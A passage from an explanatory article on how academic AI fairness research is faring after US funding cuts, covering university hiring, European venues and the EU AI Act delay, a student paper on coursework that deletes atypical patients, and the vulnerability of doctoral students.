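Universities are still hiring. UT Austin appointed David Gray Widder eight months after the first cancellations, although Texas had banned diversity offices at its public universities. FAccT's record number of submissions in January 2026 is also encouraging, though many will have come from projects that began before the cuts, or from other countries.

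Less public money would make companies more important, which is what Young and colleagues feared. An NSF grant paid Young's salary while she wrote the critique, and the British government's research agency paid part of one co-author's salary.

### Is Europe safer?

European researchers are less exposed to American politics. They have their own specialist meeting, the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, which held its fourth edition in Eindhoven in the summer of 2025. Its papers appeared in *Proceedings of Fourth European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), part of Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, the series that carried the first FAT* papers. *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (Bozkurt, Sepúlveda Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes staff and doctoral students from the Oxford Internet Institute going to the conference in Montréal, so European universities are still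 training people in the subject.

The EU's AI Act should also create work for fairness researchers. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems by more than a year, so this demand is not guaranteed either.

### The students' complaint

Some younger researchers think universities themselves draw fairness research away from the people AI harms. In *Abstracted Away*, a paper for the AIES conference, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe studying computer science. All three are now graduate students, at Cornell and Stanford, but their first story is about an introductory undergraduate data science course in which they had to predict insurance risk from medical records. The instructions were to delete patients who differed too much from the norm, and they noticed that people like themselves were among those deleted.

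One discussion question was about how this might affect the patients whose records were deleted. But a program graded the assignment, and students had to use the reduced data regardless of their answers. In the final project, students earned credit for predictive performance on a leaderboard. With heavy coursework and little time, they found it "surprisingly easy" to put their concern aside. Raman and colleagues see the same pattern in research careers, where the demand for constant output leaves little time to think about who gets hurt.

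Three people's recollections can't show how common this is. They based the paper on 16 hours of their own recorded discussions and chose the stories that best illustrated their themes. Their complaint is also mainly about AI research in computer science departments, and they describe one academic community where they felt at home. But their account fits what Fahimi and colleagues heard from senior computer scientists.

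Widder had made a related criticism at FAccT in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), arguing that the field's preference for numbers pushes aside people's experience of harm. The organisers of *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2025) asked attendees how well the conference was meeting its aims. They followed the session with an online poll and a report to FAccT's leaders, according to the summary of the resulting 2026 paper from MCML, a research centre in Munich.

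Fairness researchers can therefore criticise their own field in its main venues, and Widder got a permanent-track job after doing so. Being based in universities has protected that freedom and the salaries of professors like Bender and Fiesler quite well, but it has protected doctoral students much less. A professor who loses a grant still has a job and courses to teach, but may be unable to take on the next student. Fewer students now would mean fewer candidates to replace today's professors when they retire.
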